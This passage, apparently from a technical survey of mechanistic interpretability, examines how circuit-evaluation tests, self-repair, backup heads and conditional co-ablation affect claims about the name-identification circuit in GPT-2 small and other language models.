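The 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's margin of 3.56, so they preserved 87% of it. But an appendix table in the same paper implies a margin of 2.62 for the circuit, or 74%. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used sentences from a single template and reported 3.24 for the circuit against 4.11 for the model, or 79%. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reported 3.12 against 3.48, or 90%. At a pass mark of 80%, the circuit would pass in two of these four measurements.

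Completeness is much harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets and every set of heads with the same role, and found only small differences between the circuit and the model. They then built subsets one head at a time, each time drawing a random sample of heads and adding the one that made the difference largest. This greedy search found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

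The stripped circuit and the stripped model differ only in the parts outside the circuit, so those parts must matter a great deal in such cases. The 26 heads are therefore not a complete list by the paper's own criterion. The sets of heads whose removal revealed this had no obvious interpretation. One consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and another of a negative head, an induction head and both previous-token heads.

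The appendix table also suggests that parts outside the circuit help to compensate when the name movers are removed. Removing the three name movers lowers the margin by 19% in the circuit alone (from 2.62 to 2.11), compared with 5% in the full model.

### When does the minimality test count a head as needed?

Every head passed the minimality test, meaning that removing it changed the margin by at least 1% of 3.56 in some context. These examples from Wang and colleagues' appendix show that the contexts differ greatly. All margins are for the circuit alone.

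| Head tested | Heads already removed | Margin before | Margin after | Change as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 (name mover) | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 9.6 (name mover) | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 11.10 (negative) | The other negative head | 3.27 | 4.07 | 22% |
| 8.10 (S-inhibition) | The other three S-inhibition heads | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 11.2 (backup) | All three name movers and four other backups | 1.37 | 0.95 | 12% |
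| 9.0 (backup) | All three name movers, the other seven backups and both negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Most heads count as needed only after other heads have been removed. For head 9.0, twelve others were removed, nearly half the circuit. This is because the criterion counts a head as needed if it matters in at least one context, such as when a particular set of other heads is missing. A single knockout tests whether the head matters only when everything else is intact.

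The test also counts a change in either direction. Head 9.6 passes because the circuit performs better without it once the other name movers have been removed. The negative heads pass for the same reason.

If the pass mark is fixed and adding components never turns a pass into a fail, a component makes the difference between passing and failing in some context exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. This is because when a passing set fails without the component, every subset without it also fails, so any minimal sufficient set within the passing set must contain it. The minimality criterion therefore allows a circuit to include the whole union of minimal sufficient sets, and the completeness criterion favors including it. The figure of 26 heads is thus closer to the size of that union than to the size of any one minimal sufficient set.

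However, Wang and colleagues didn't set a pass mark for the test. Removing head 9.0 lowers the circuit's score from about 13% of the full margin to 12%, so in that context the head would change the verdict only if the pass mark were around 12%. No one would normally say that a model retaining so little of the margin performs the task.

A threshold of 1% is also hard to interpret without knowing how much an irrelevant component would change the margin. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes a baseline for circuits made of edges. Its test adds a random path to the circuit, then measures the effect of knocking out one edge of that path. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution to compare with the effects of knocking out the circuit's own edges.

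### A circuit of 13 heads

For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a 13-head "naive circuit" from the heads with the clearest roles: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, two induction heads, two duplicate-token heads and the two previous-token heads. It leaves out all eight backups, both negative heads, and the three induction and duplicate-token heads with less distinct attention patterns.

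Run alone, these 13 heads came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the larger 26-head circuit came within 0.46, so the smaller set was at least as faithful. One likely reason is that the larger circuit includes the negative heads, which lower the margin. According to the appendix table, removing those two heads raises the circuit's margin from 2.62 to 4.07. The naive circuit omits both the negative heads and the backups, which can raise the margin, so the two omissions partly offset each other.

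The keep-only test can't show what the naive circuit is missing, because it runs the circuit with the name movers on. The backups matter little then, so a circuit can leave them out and score almost as well. The difference appears when the same heads are removed from both the circuit and the full model. Without its name movers, the naive circuit has no heads left whose role is to copy a name to the output, while the full model loses only 5% of its margin. Wang and colleagues found that removing random sets of heads, or every head with a given role, often left the full model with a much higher margin than the naive circuit, whereas the 26-head circuit's margin stayed close to the full model's.

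Under the greedy search, however, the two circuits did about equally badly. The additional 13 heads make the circuit match the model better under some kinds of damage, but they don't make it complete.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) treat this as a general difficulty in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Many circuits may be equally faithful, but a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. They wanted to show that their own circuits were complete, but the test took a lot of computation and they saw no clear way to choose which ablations to try. Instead, they ranked edges by the absolute size of their effects, so that edges that lower the model's score could also enter the circuit.

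### What automated pruning keeps

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, the greedy edge-pruning search that Chen and colleagues later analysed on OR gates. On this task, Conmy and colleagues scored circuits by KL divergence, which measures how far a circuit's output probabilities differ from the full model's. ACDC removes an edge if its removal increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold.

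With a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads, all among the 26. Conmy and colleagues report that these nine are sufficient for the task. They include name movers and S-inhibition heads but no backup or negative heads. The paper lists previous-token heads among the nine in one passage and among the missing heads in another.

ACDC's search order makes it more likely to discard the backups. It starts from the output and tests connections from later layers first and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads first. It therefore tests the direct connections of six of the eight backups (11.9, 11.2, 10.10, 10.6, 10.2 and 10.1) before those of any name mover. All three name movers are still on at that point, so cutting a backup's connection should make little difference. Conmy and colleagues had already seen this limitation with OR gates in a toy transformer.

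Negative heads disappear for a different reason. When ACDC scores circuits by the margin, cutting a negative head's connection improves the score, so ACDC removes the connection. With this score, ACDC didn't recover the negative heads at any threshold, and some of the circuits it produced had margins above 15, about four times that of the full model. KL divergence penalises departures from the full model's output in either direction, but with it ACDC recovered the negative heads only when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.00398. The resulting circuit had 443 of the model's 32,923 edges and included many heads outside the 26, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

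The same pruning method therefore gives circuits ranging from nine heads to many more, depending on the threshold. The number of edges also depends on how an edge is defined. Nainani and colleagues represent the 26-head circuit with 110 edges, while Conmy and colleagues represent it with 1,041 because they count each head's three kinds of input separately and include connections with the MLP layers.

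These choices also affect how researchers judge search methods. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC partly by how well it recovered the 1,041 edges, and *CircuitKIT* measures overlap with a list of heads that includes the backups. A search that finds a small circuit sufficient for the task scores lower on such a comparison for every backup it leaves out. Conmy and colleagues caution that the reference circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

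### The circuit on other prompts

Wang and colleagues used their account of the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when the right name is repeated too. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

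Nainani and colleagues ran the 26-head circuit on its own on similar prompts, with the right name appearing two or three times. The circuit did better than the full model, though it should have done even worse.

| Times the right name appears | Full model's margin | Margin of the original circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
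| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The keep-only test itself caused this result. In the original circuit, the duplicate-token heads receive information only from the second "John", because other routes had little effect on the original prompts. The test ablates those other routes, so the circuit can detect that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is. It then discards "John", which happens to be correct. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it attends much more to "John". If the test required only a minimum score, this circuit would pass on all three kinds of prompt, although on two of them it reaches the answer differently from the full model.

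Nainani and colleagues restored the routes from the repeated mentions of "Mary" to make the circuit more faithful. This added 10 edges for prompts with two mentions and 20 for prompts with three. The circuit's margins fell to 1.62 and 0.97, or 77% and 79% of the model's. Both circuits still had the same 26 heads, which they take as evidence that the model reuses its components on new prompts.

That evidence is weaker for the backups than for the other heads. Nainani and colleagues started with all 26 heads and added edges, so the backups stayed in the circuit by default. They used path patching to look for name movers and the heads that feed them, and found the same ones as before. They ran those checks with the name movers on, when the backups have little direct effect.

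The model may not use the circuit in the same way even across the original prompts. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) breaks the model's activations into finer-grained features and compares sentences that begin "When Mary and John" with ones that begin "When John and Mary". Its results largely agree with the head-level circuit, but the model uses subtly different mechanisms for the two name orders, and averaging over both would hide this difference.

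## How do later layers make up for a removed part?

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers in GPT-2 small, the margin fell by only about 5%, even though these heads add more to it than any others. An ablation changes nothing before the removed component, so the compensation must come from later in the model. Researchers call this self-repair and measure it by comparing how much the margin actually falls with how much it would fall if nothing else changed.

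### The self-repair equation

A token's logit is a sum of direct effects, as long as the final normalisation keeps the same scale. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use this to split the effect of ablating a head on the correct next token's logit:

change in logit = change in the head's direct effect + self-repair

Self-repair is itself a sum:

self-repair = changes in the direct effects of later heads + changes in the direct effects of later MLP layers + effect of rescaling

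They measure the first two terms and obtain the rescaling term by subtraction.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 on a logit, and ablating the head reduces that effect to zero. If the logit falls by only 0.3, self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7, or 70% of the direct effect. A researcher who calls a head necessary when removing it lowers the logit by at least 0.5 would call this one unnecessary, although its direct effect is twice the threshold. Another head with the same direct effect but 40% self-repair would count as necessary, because removing it lowers the logit by 0.6.

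Self-repair can also be negative. If removing the same head causes a drop of 1.5, later components must have relied on its output and do worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. Repair and breakage can occur together, and the equation gives only their net result. The equation is also of little use for heads that work mainly through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads that steer the name movers, because these heads have little direct effect to restore.

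### The hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should continue with "baseball". They ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn at the last position of the prompt, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. After each ablation, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

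McGrath and colleagues expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as removing its direct effect alone, because the ablation might also disrupt later layers. In most layers and on most prompts, it did less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

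Late MLP layers compensated differently. Many of them lower the logit of the top-ranked token in the intact model, and ablating an attention layer made them lower it less.

At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how the network changed. On average, it was incomplete at every layer after the 13th. Attention layers contributed more of the compensation after early ablations, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers reducing the logit less than usual. Much of the 70% therefore did not come from one layer taking over another's work.

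The experiment also tested Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout causes the compensation. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. Dropout may still have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2, whose design includes it.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads in GPT-2, Llama-7B and several open Pythia models, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They used text from The Pile, a large and varied training dataset, with a million tokens for the smaller models.

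A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so the self-repair averages cover only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. They may not hold for the other 98%.

Many heads in the later layers of these models were repaired, but usually only in part. Repair also varied greatly from token to token. Two heads in Pythia-410M were clearly repaired on average, yet some tokens showed almost no repair, and others showed so much that the right token's logit rose after the ablation. For another head, 20.14, the change in that logit after ablation had no clear relation to the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for every late head, fits the data.

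A head can therefore be necessary on one prompt and unnecessary on a similar one, which an average over prompts would hide. Rushing and Nanda think this is often tolerable for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out when an ablation underestimates their effects. But borderline components are more likely to be misclassified, and on narrow tasks the repair can be complete.

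### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Some of the repaired heads in Pythia-1B were in its last layer. Each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel in this model, so no other head or MLP could respond to those ablations. The repair came from the final normalisation step, LayerNorm.

LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the right token often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. If no other component changes, Rushing and Nanda's formula for the effect can be rearranged as:

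new logit = (S/S′) × (old logit + change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose the logit is 10 before ablation, the head's direct effect is 1.0 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit after ablation is 1.02 × 9 = 9.18, so removing the head lowers the logit by 0.82 instead of 1.0. That counts as 18% repair, although every remaining component has the same output as before.

Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it can't change which token ranks first or restore a margin that has fallen to zero. But it can raise a remaining positive margin above a pass mark. If the numbers above were margins, removing the head would leave 90% of the original margin without rescaling and 91.8% with it. At a pass mark of 91%, the head would be necessary only without rescaling.

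The replacement value affects how often S shrinks. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, S shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation could raise the right token's logit even when the head had been supporting it.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect, though they sometimes describe this figure as a share of self-repair. In the example with 70% repair, rescaling would supply 0.3 of the 0.7, or 43% of the repair. They capped each token's share between 0% and 100% because the uncapped values were too extreme to average. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the effect is substantial, not as a precise measurement.

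### Erasure neurons and copy suppression

Self-repair can also come from components that normally work against the removed one. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which one component adds x to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. This is again 70% repair, even though no other component has taken over the removed component's role.

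They looked for this pattern in individual MLP neurons. After ablating a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, they picked the neuron that repaired most on each token. Before the ablation, this neuron had usually been lowering the right token's logit, and afterwards it lowered it less, even though the MLP layer as a whole was raising that logit. In Llama-7B, one of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer often made up for 10% of a head's direct effect.

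Rushing and Nanda call these erasure neurons sparse, but they suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer also change slightly, in directions that largely cancel out. The effects of the strongest neurons can therefore add up to more than the total repair. The strongest neurons also differ between prompts. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest.

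Attention heads can have the same function. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, use the phrase "All's fair in love and" to explain what negative head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small:

1. Earlier components predict "love", a word that has already appeared.
2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

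The head's weights support this account. When McDougall and colleagues gave the head a simplified input representing the prediction of a single token, it attended most strongly to that token for 96% of the vocabulary. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 77% of its effect on ordinary web text remained.

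In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary" and the negative heads suppress her name. Ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of later heads and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair.

Most of the rest came from the backup heads, which attend to "Mary" more when the name movers are removed and copy the name themselves. It is still unclear what they respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' signal that directly represents "Mary", most backup heads behaved much as before.

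Negative heads can also compensate for each other. Ablating head 10.7 leaves the prediction stronger when it reaches head 11.10, which then suppresses it more. Single knockouts can therefore underestimate the effect of negative heads too.

### Which kinds of repair should add components to a count?

A backup and a brake can produce identical results when the main component is ablated. In the two toy models below, head A adds 3 to the margin and head C adds a fixed amount. The third head is a brake in one model and a backup in the other. Ablating a head sets its output to zero.

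| | Third head is a brake | Third head is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of C | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third head, A intact | −1.5 | 0 |
| Third head, A ablated | 0 | 1.5 |
| Full margin | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Margin without A | 3 | 3 |
| Margin without A and the third head | 3 | 1.5 |

In both models, removing A lowers the margin by 1.5 instead of 3, so the repair is 50%. At a pass mark of 60%, A isn't individually necessary in either model. Removing the third head as well halves the remaining margin in the model where that head is a backup, but changes nothing in the model where it is a brake.

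With the brake, the minimal sufficient sets are therefore {A} and {C}, while with the backup they are {A} and {backup, C}. So when we count all the components that could support the behaviour, we should include a backup that repeats the lost computation but not a brake, because releasing a brake only lets other components' contributions through. Rescaling adds no components either.

A brake does belong in the circuit if the test also rejects margins far above the original, as in the earlier three-head model with a negative head. It then belongs because of its effect in the intact model, whether or not it contributes to self-repair.

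Some heads both stop suppressing the answer and start supporting it. For example, head 10.7 went from lowering the margin to raising it after the name movers were knocked out. The part of this change up to zero is reduced suppression, and any part above zero is new support for the answer.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that already exists in the intact model. Its main experiments use a true-or-false task in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Instead of deleting the signal from the one or two neurons that matter most, they vary its strength, λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is halfway between its values for a true statement and a matching false one, and at −1 the two values are swapped. The contribution of a later component to the correct verdict is then approximately

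own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal and γ is the strength of the response. The analysis covered 81 later components, mostly smaller than a head. Of these, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of them had a negative γ, meaning that they contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths fairly well. This is evidence against backups that stay off until the signal falls below some threshold. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach in the name task followed the same rule, all with a negative γ.

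However, whether a component should be counted depends on whether it supports the answer after the main signal is gone, and we can't determine that from a negative γ alone. If γ = −1 and own = 0, the component contributes −1 normally and 0 at the midpoint, so it is a brake. If own = 1 instead, it contributes 0 normally and 1 at the midpoint, so it is a dormant backup. We also can't infer how common brakes are from the 52 negative responses, because the components were chosen for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsehood.

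### Repair in newer and larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate the release of copy suppression from other kinds of repair. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, ablating the ten heads that contributed most to choosing the right name led to a total repair of 0.97 logits. Copy-suppression heads supplied 0.32 by suppressing the name less, other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, and rescaling supplied about 0.14. Excluding rescaling, copy suppression accounts for 39% of the repair. McDougall and colleagues found the same share in GPT-2 small, although their figure covers only attention heads.

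Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, ablating enough of these heads in each to remove about 0.8 logits of direct effect. The table shows their results on 2,000 new prompts for the name task. The last column is the total repair divided by the direct effect removed.

| Model | Direct effect removed | Less copy suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Rescaling | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
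| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 32% |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage and ended with slightly larger margins than before, while the three larger models repaired less than half. The repair came mostly from copy suppression in the 410M model and almost entirely from other heads in the next two sizes.

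With one trained model per size, it is hard to tell how much of this pattern is due to size alone. The figures for other heads are also net sums. Holding the main responding heads at their normal outputs made the damage worse in every model, so the larger models still have useful backups. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in other heads may partly cancel the backups' contribution, but they didn't test this.

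When there is less repair, ablation results are closer to direct effects, but repair can still change whether a set of heads counts as a breaking set in the 12B model. The model's normal margin is about 4.3, so the ablated heads' direct effect is about 20% of the margin, but removing them reduces the margin by only 13%. At a pass mark of 85%, these heads are not a breaking set, though they would be expected to be one based on their direct effect.

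The amount of repair measured depends on the experiment. Pythia-6.9B repaired 32% of the damage, while the similarly sized Chinchilla model in the hydra effect study restored about 70% at its middle layers. The two studies used different tasks, removed different kinds of components and scored the output differently, so neither figure is a general repair rate for models of that size.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in undamaged models. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to cancel part of the previous layer's output. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed the output, the next layer could instead write in the missing output's direction, especially early in the network.

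This suggests that newer model families also have components whose opposition weakens after an ablation. However, the study compared the directions of layer outputs and didn't measure how much of a particular answer survived. The pattern also can't explain self-repair in general, because it was absent in GPT-2, which does repair itself.

### Why would a model repair itself?

Trained models can recover from ablation even though their heads are never ablated in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this ability may help during training. If training updates occasionally break a component, a model with substitutes will be less affected. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture.

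Self-repair may instead be a side effect. Rescaling clearly is, because it follows from how normalisation works. Rushing and Nanda warn that other cases may also arise because ablations put the model into states that no real text would produce. Still, some compensation depends on what was removed and not just on the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) showed this in a vision model by comparing ablations with equally large changes that were unrelated to what the removed block had computed.

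Suppression may be useful in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues suggest that copy suppression prevents overconfidence or corrects a tendency of earlier layers to repeat words. Gupta and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the smaller Pythia models have more suppression to release. In the four smallest, the margin between the two names overshoots, rising above its final value partway through the network and then falling. In the two largest, it is highest at the output. Suppression and the overshoot also broadly developed together during training, although this doesn't show that one caused the other. The overshoot disappeared when Gupta and colleagues compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name.

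Rushing and Nanda suggest that iterative inference, in which each layer refines the answer held in the residual stream, could explain why a backup head starts copying the right name, which weaker suppression can't explain. In this account, several heads may be able to copy the name, and the earliest one does so and adds a signal to the stream that the name has been copied. If that head is ablated, the signal is missing and a later head copies the name.

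Some of their experiments support this. The backup heads also copied names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Some heads contributed less when their own output was added to their input, as if it signalled that the task was complete, but others contributed more. Rushing and Nanda also saw no sign of repair for previous-token and induction heads, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. The idea is also hard to reconcile with circuits that need several steps in a fixed order, because a later head can't easily redo a step that other heads have already relied on.

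## How can parts that matter only after a failure be found?

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small because they knocked out all three name movers at once. Most circuit searches instead score each component while the rest of the model is intact, when a backup may contribute very little. Researchers have since tried comparing each component before and after a knockout, ablating groups of components together, and repeating a search after deleting the first circuit it found.

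### Why scores from the intact model miss backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model. They construct a model with a primary path and two other components, b and n. Let q be 1 when the primary path works and 0 when it is off. The activations of b and n are both 1 unless an experimenter ablates them. The model's support for the right answer is

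q + (1 − q) × (activation of b)

and does not depend on n.

When q = 1, the second term is zero, so the support is 1 regardless of b's activation. Ablating either b or n has no effect, and the gradient of the output with respect to either activation is also zero. Any score calculated from a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore give b and n the same value. When q = 0, the support equals b's activation, so ablating b destroys the answer, while ablating n still has no effect.

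The proof covers only scores that treat each component separately. It doesn't rule out finding backups in the intact model by other means, such as checking which words a head attends to or which other heads are active at the same time.

### The conditional co-ablation score

Gong and colleagues propose measuring each component twice. The analyst first chooses a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and the procedure then has five steps:

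1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate component u alone and record the change in the logits, δ(u).
3. Ablate all of S and record the logits again.
4. Ablate each candidate together with S and record the change from step 3, δ(u | S).
5. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

The score is thus

size of δ(u | S) − size of δ(u)

and a high score means that the component matters more once S is gone.

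The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. This variance is then averaged over prompts. If "Mary" has a probability of 50% and an ablation lowers only her logit, by 0.2, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.01. Changing every logit by the same amount gives a variance of zero, as it should, because the probabilities stay the same. The calculation does not require knowing the right answer.

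The score can separate a backup from a brake. In the earlier toy models, removing head A raised the backup's contribution from 0 to 1.5 and the brake's from −1.5 to 0, so the backup's score is positive and the brake's is negative. But a head that switches from subtracting 1 to adding 1 would score about zero, because ablating it changes the margin by the same size before and after the switch, though in opposite directions. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small changes sign in this way.

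Gong and colleagues also show that the subtraction measures interactions between components. The interaction between two components is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of their separate effects. For a larger set, it is the joint effect minus the single effects and all interactions within smaller subsets. If the effects keep their signs, the difference δ(u | S) − δ(u) equals the sum of all interactions between u and one or more members of S. With three name movers in S, this sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. The procedure gives the total without measuring each term, but positive and negative terms can cancel.

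Interactions among more than two components can matter. Suppose that any one of components A, B and C is enough to produce the answer. Removing one or two of them has no effect, so every individual effect and pairwise interaction is zero, and the whole effect is a three-way interaction. C therefore has a nonzero score if S = {A, B}, but B and C both score zero if S = {A}, because either one is still enough to produce the answer.

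For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, the method takes 283 ablation runs over the set of prompts. With 48 prompts, scoring the whole model took about 6 seconds on one GPU, and scoring Llama 3.1 8B took 6 minutes.

### Recovering the eight documented backups

Gong and colleagues tested the score on the name task, with the three name movers as S and zero ablation as the method. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

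| Ranking | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP\*, the best of the gradient estimates | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation after removing S | Damaged | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Activity that varies with that of the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |
| Change in direct effect on the margin | Both | 0.971 |

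The heads with large ablation effects in the damaged model include some that already mattered before the damage, and subtracting each head's effect in the intact model removes most of these. However, two measurements of the intact model did about as well. The proof doesn't cover them because they use more than each head's own effect. One uses knowledge of which heads are the name movers, and the other uses the fact that backups read the right name.

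Despite the high ROC-AUC, only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were documented backups, and the top 20 contained about six.

The comparison favours methods that use a knockout, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects after a knockout. Gong and colleagues therefore used the intact model alone to build a second reference set of five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute weakly. Three of the five were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, and single ablation scored 0.444.

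The choice of S matters more than the amount of damage. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues selected the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth and in how much their removal affected the output. The average score was only 0.40 with these sets as S, compared with 0.69 with the S-inhibition heads as S. A single name mover as S gave 0.94, so an incomplete set was enough.

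### How much do the backups contribute?

Gong and colleagues measured the heads' direct effects on the margin before and after removing the name movers. The rows don't add up to the margin because components other than heads also contribute to it.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
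| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The eight backups already contributed a combined 0.57 in the intact model, or 22% of the margin, and this roughly tripled after the knockout. They also responded gradually as the name movers were removed one by one, with the average loss from ablating a backup rising from 0.05 to 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The experiment therefore tests whether the score can find weak contributors that become stronger, which is easier than finding the perfectly hidden backup in the proof.

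The backups also supplied only about half of the compensation. Their contribution rose by 1.11, while the other heads' contribution rose by 1.17. Some of the other heads' increase probably comes from weaker suppression by the negative heads.

Even so, the backups greatly affect the result of a joint ablation. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing all 11 heads lowered it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of their single-ablation effects (0.67). At a pass mark of 70% of the original margin, the two groups form a breaking set only when combined, because removing both leaves 49% of the margin while removing either one leaves at least 88%.

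A freezing test measures the compensation more directly. The experimenter knocks out the name movers but holds a chosen group of heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. Freezing a backup head removes only its response to the knockout, whereas ablating it would also remove what it contributed before.

| Heads frozen | Further loss of margin | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
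| The eight documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by shared activity with the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top eight by AtP\* | 1.36 | 0 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

The heads that conditional co-ablation selects carry part of the repair. But a large loss doesn't show that the frozen heads are backups, since the AtP\* group contained none of the documented backups. Freezing a negative head, for example, can also produce a large loss, because the head would keep suppressing "Mary" at full strength.

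Gong and colleagues then added the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model, and measured incompleteness as the gap between the margins each lost. Adding the eight heads reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24. The gap was 0.50 after adding random heads and 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects in the damaged model reduced it to 0.18, although only one of those was a documented backup. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the circuit contains the right heads. The test also checks only one of the many removals that the completeness criterion covers.

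Finally, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with either the selected eight heads or the documented backups. The margins differed by 0.99 on average. They describe this as a close match, but the difference is large compared with the original margin of 2.57, and random heads gave a difference of 1.24.

### Other behaviours and models

No other model has a documented list of backups to test against. For other behaviours, Gong and colleagues removed a primary set of heads, then froze each head separately and used the loss to measure how much repair that head carried. They did this for four primary sets (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), with three prompt formats each.

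The rank correlation between the conditional score and the measured repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.204 for the name movers and 0.030 for the duplicate-token heads. The score is therefore only a weak guide to which heads perform the repair, even for the name movers, where it ranks the documented backups highly.

They also tried the method on eight models from six other families, with up to 8 billion parameters, using repeated sequences of random tokens. S was each model's four strongest induction heads. Removing S and the ten other heads that the method scored highest did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as removing S and ten random heads. Removing S and ten heads chosen by single ablation did more damage than the method's choices in three of the eight models, and choosing the ten by AtP\* did slightly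 more on average. The experiment doesn't establish that the selected heads were backups, because removing heads that were already important would also increase the damage.

### Interactions hidden in activation patching

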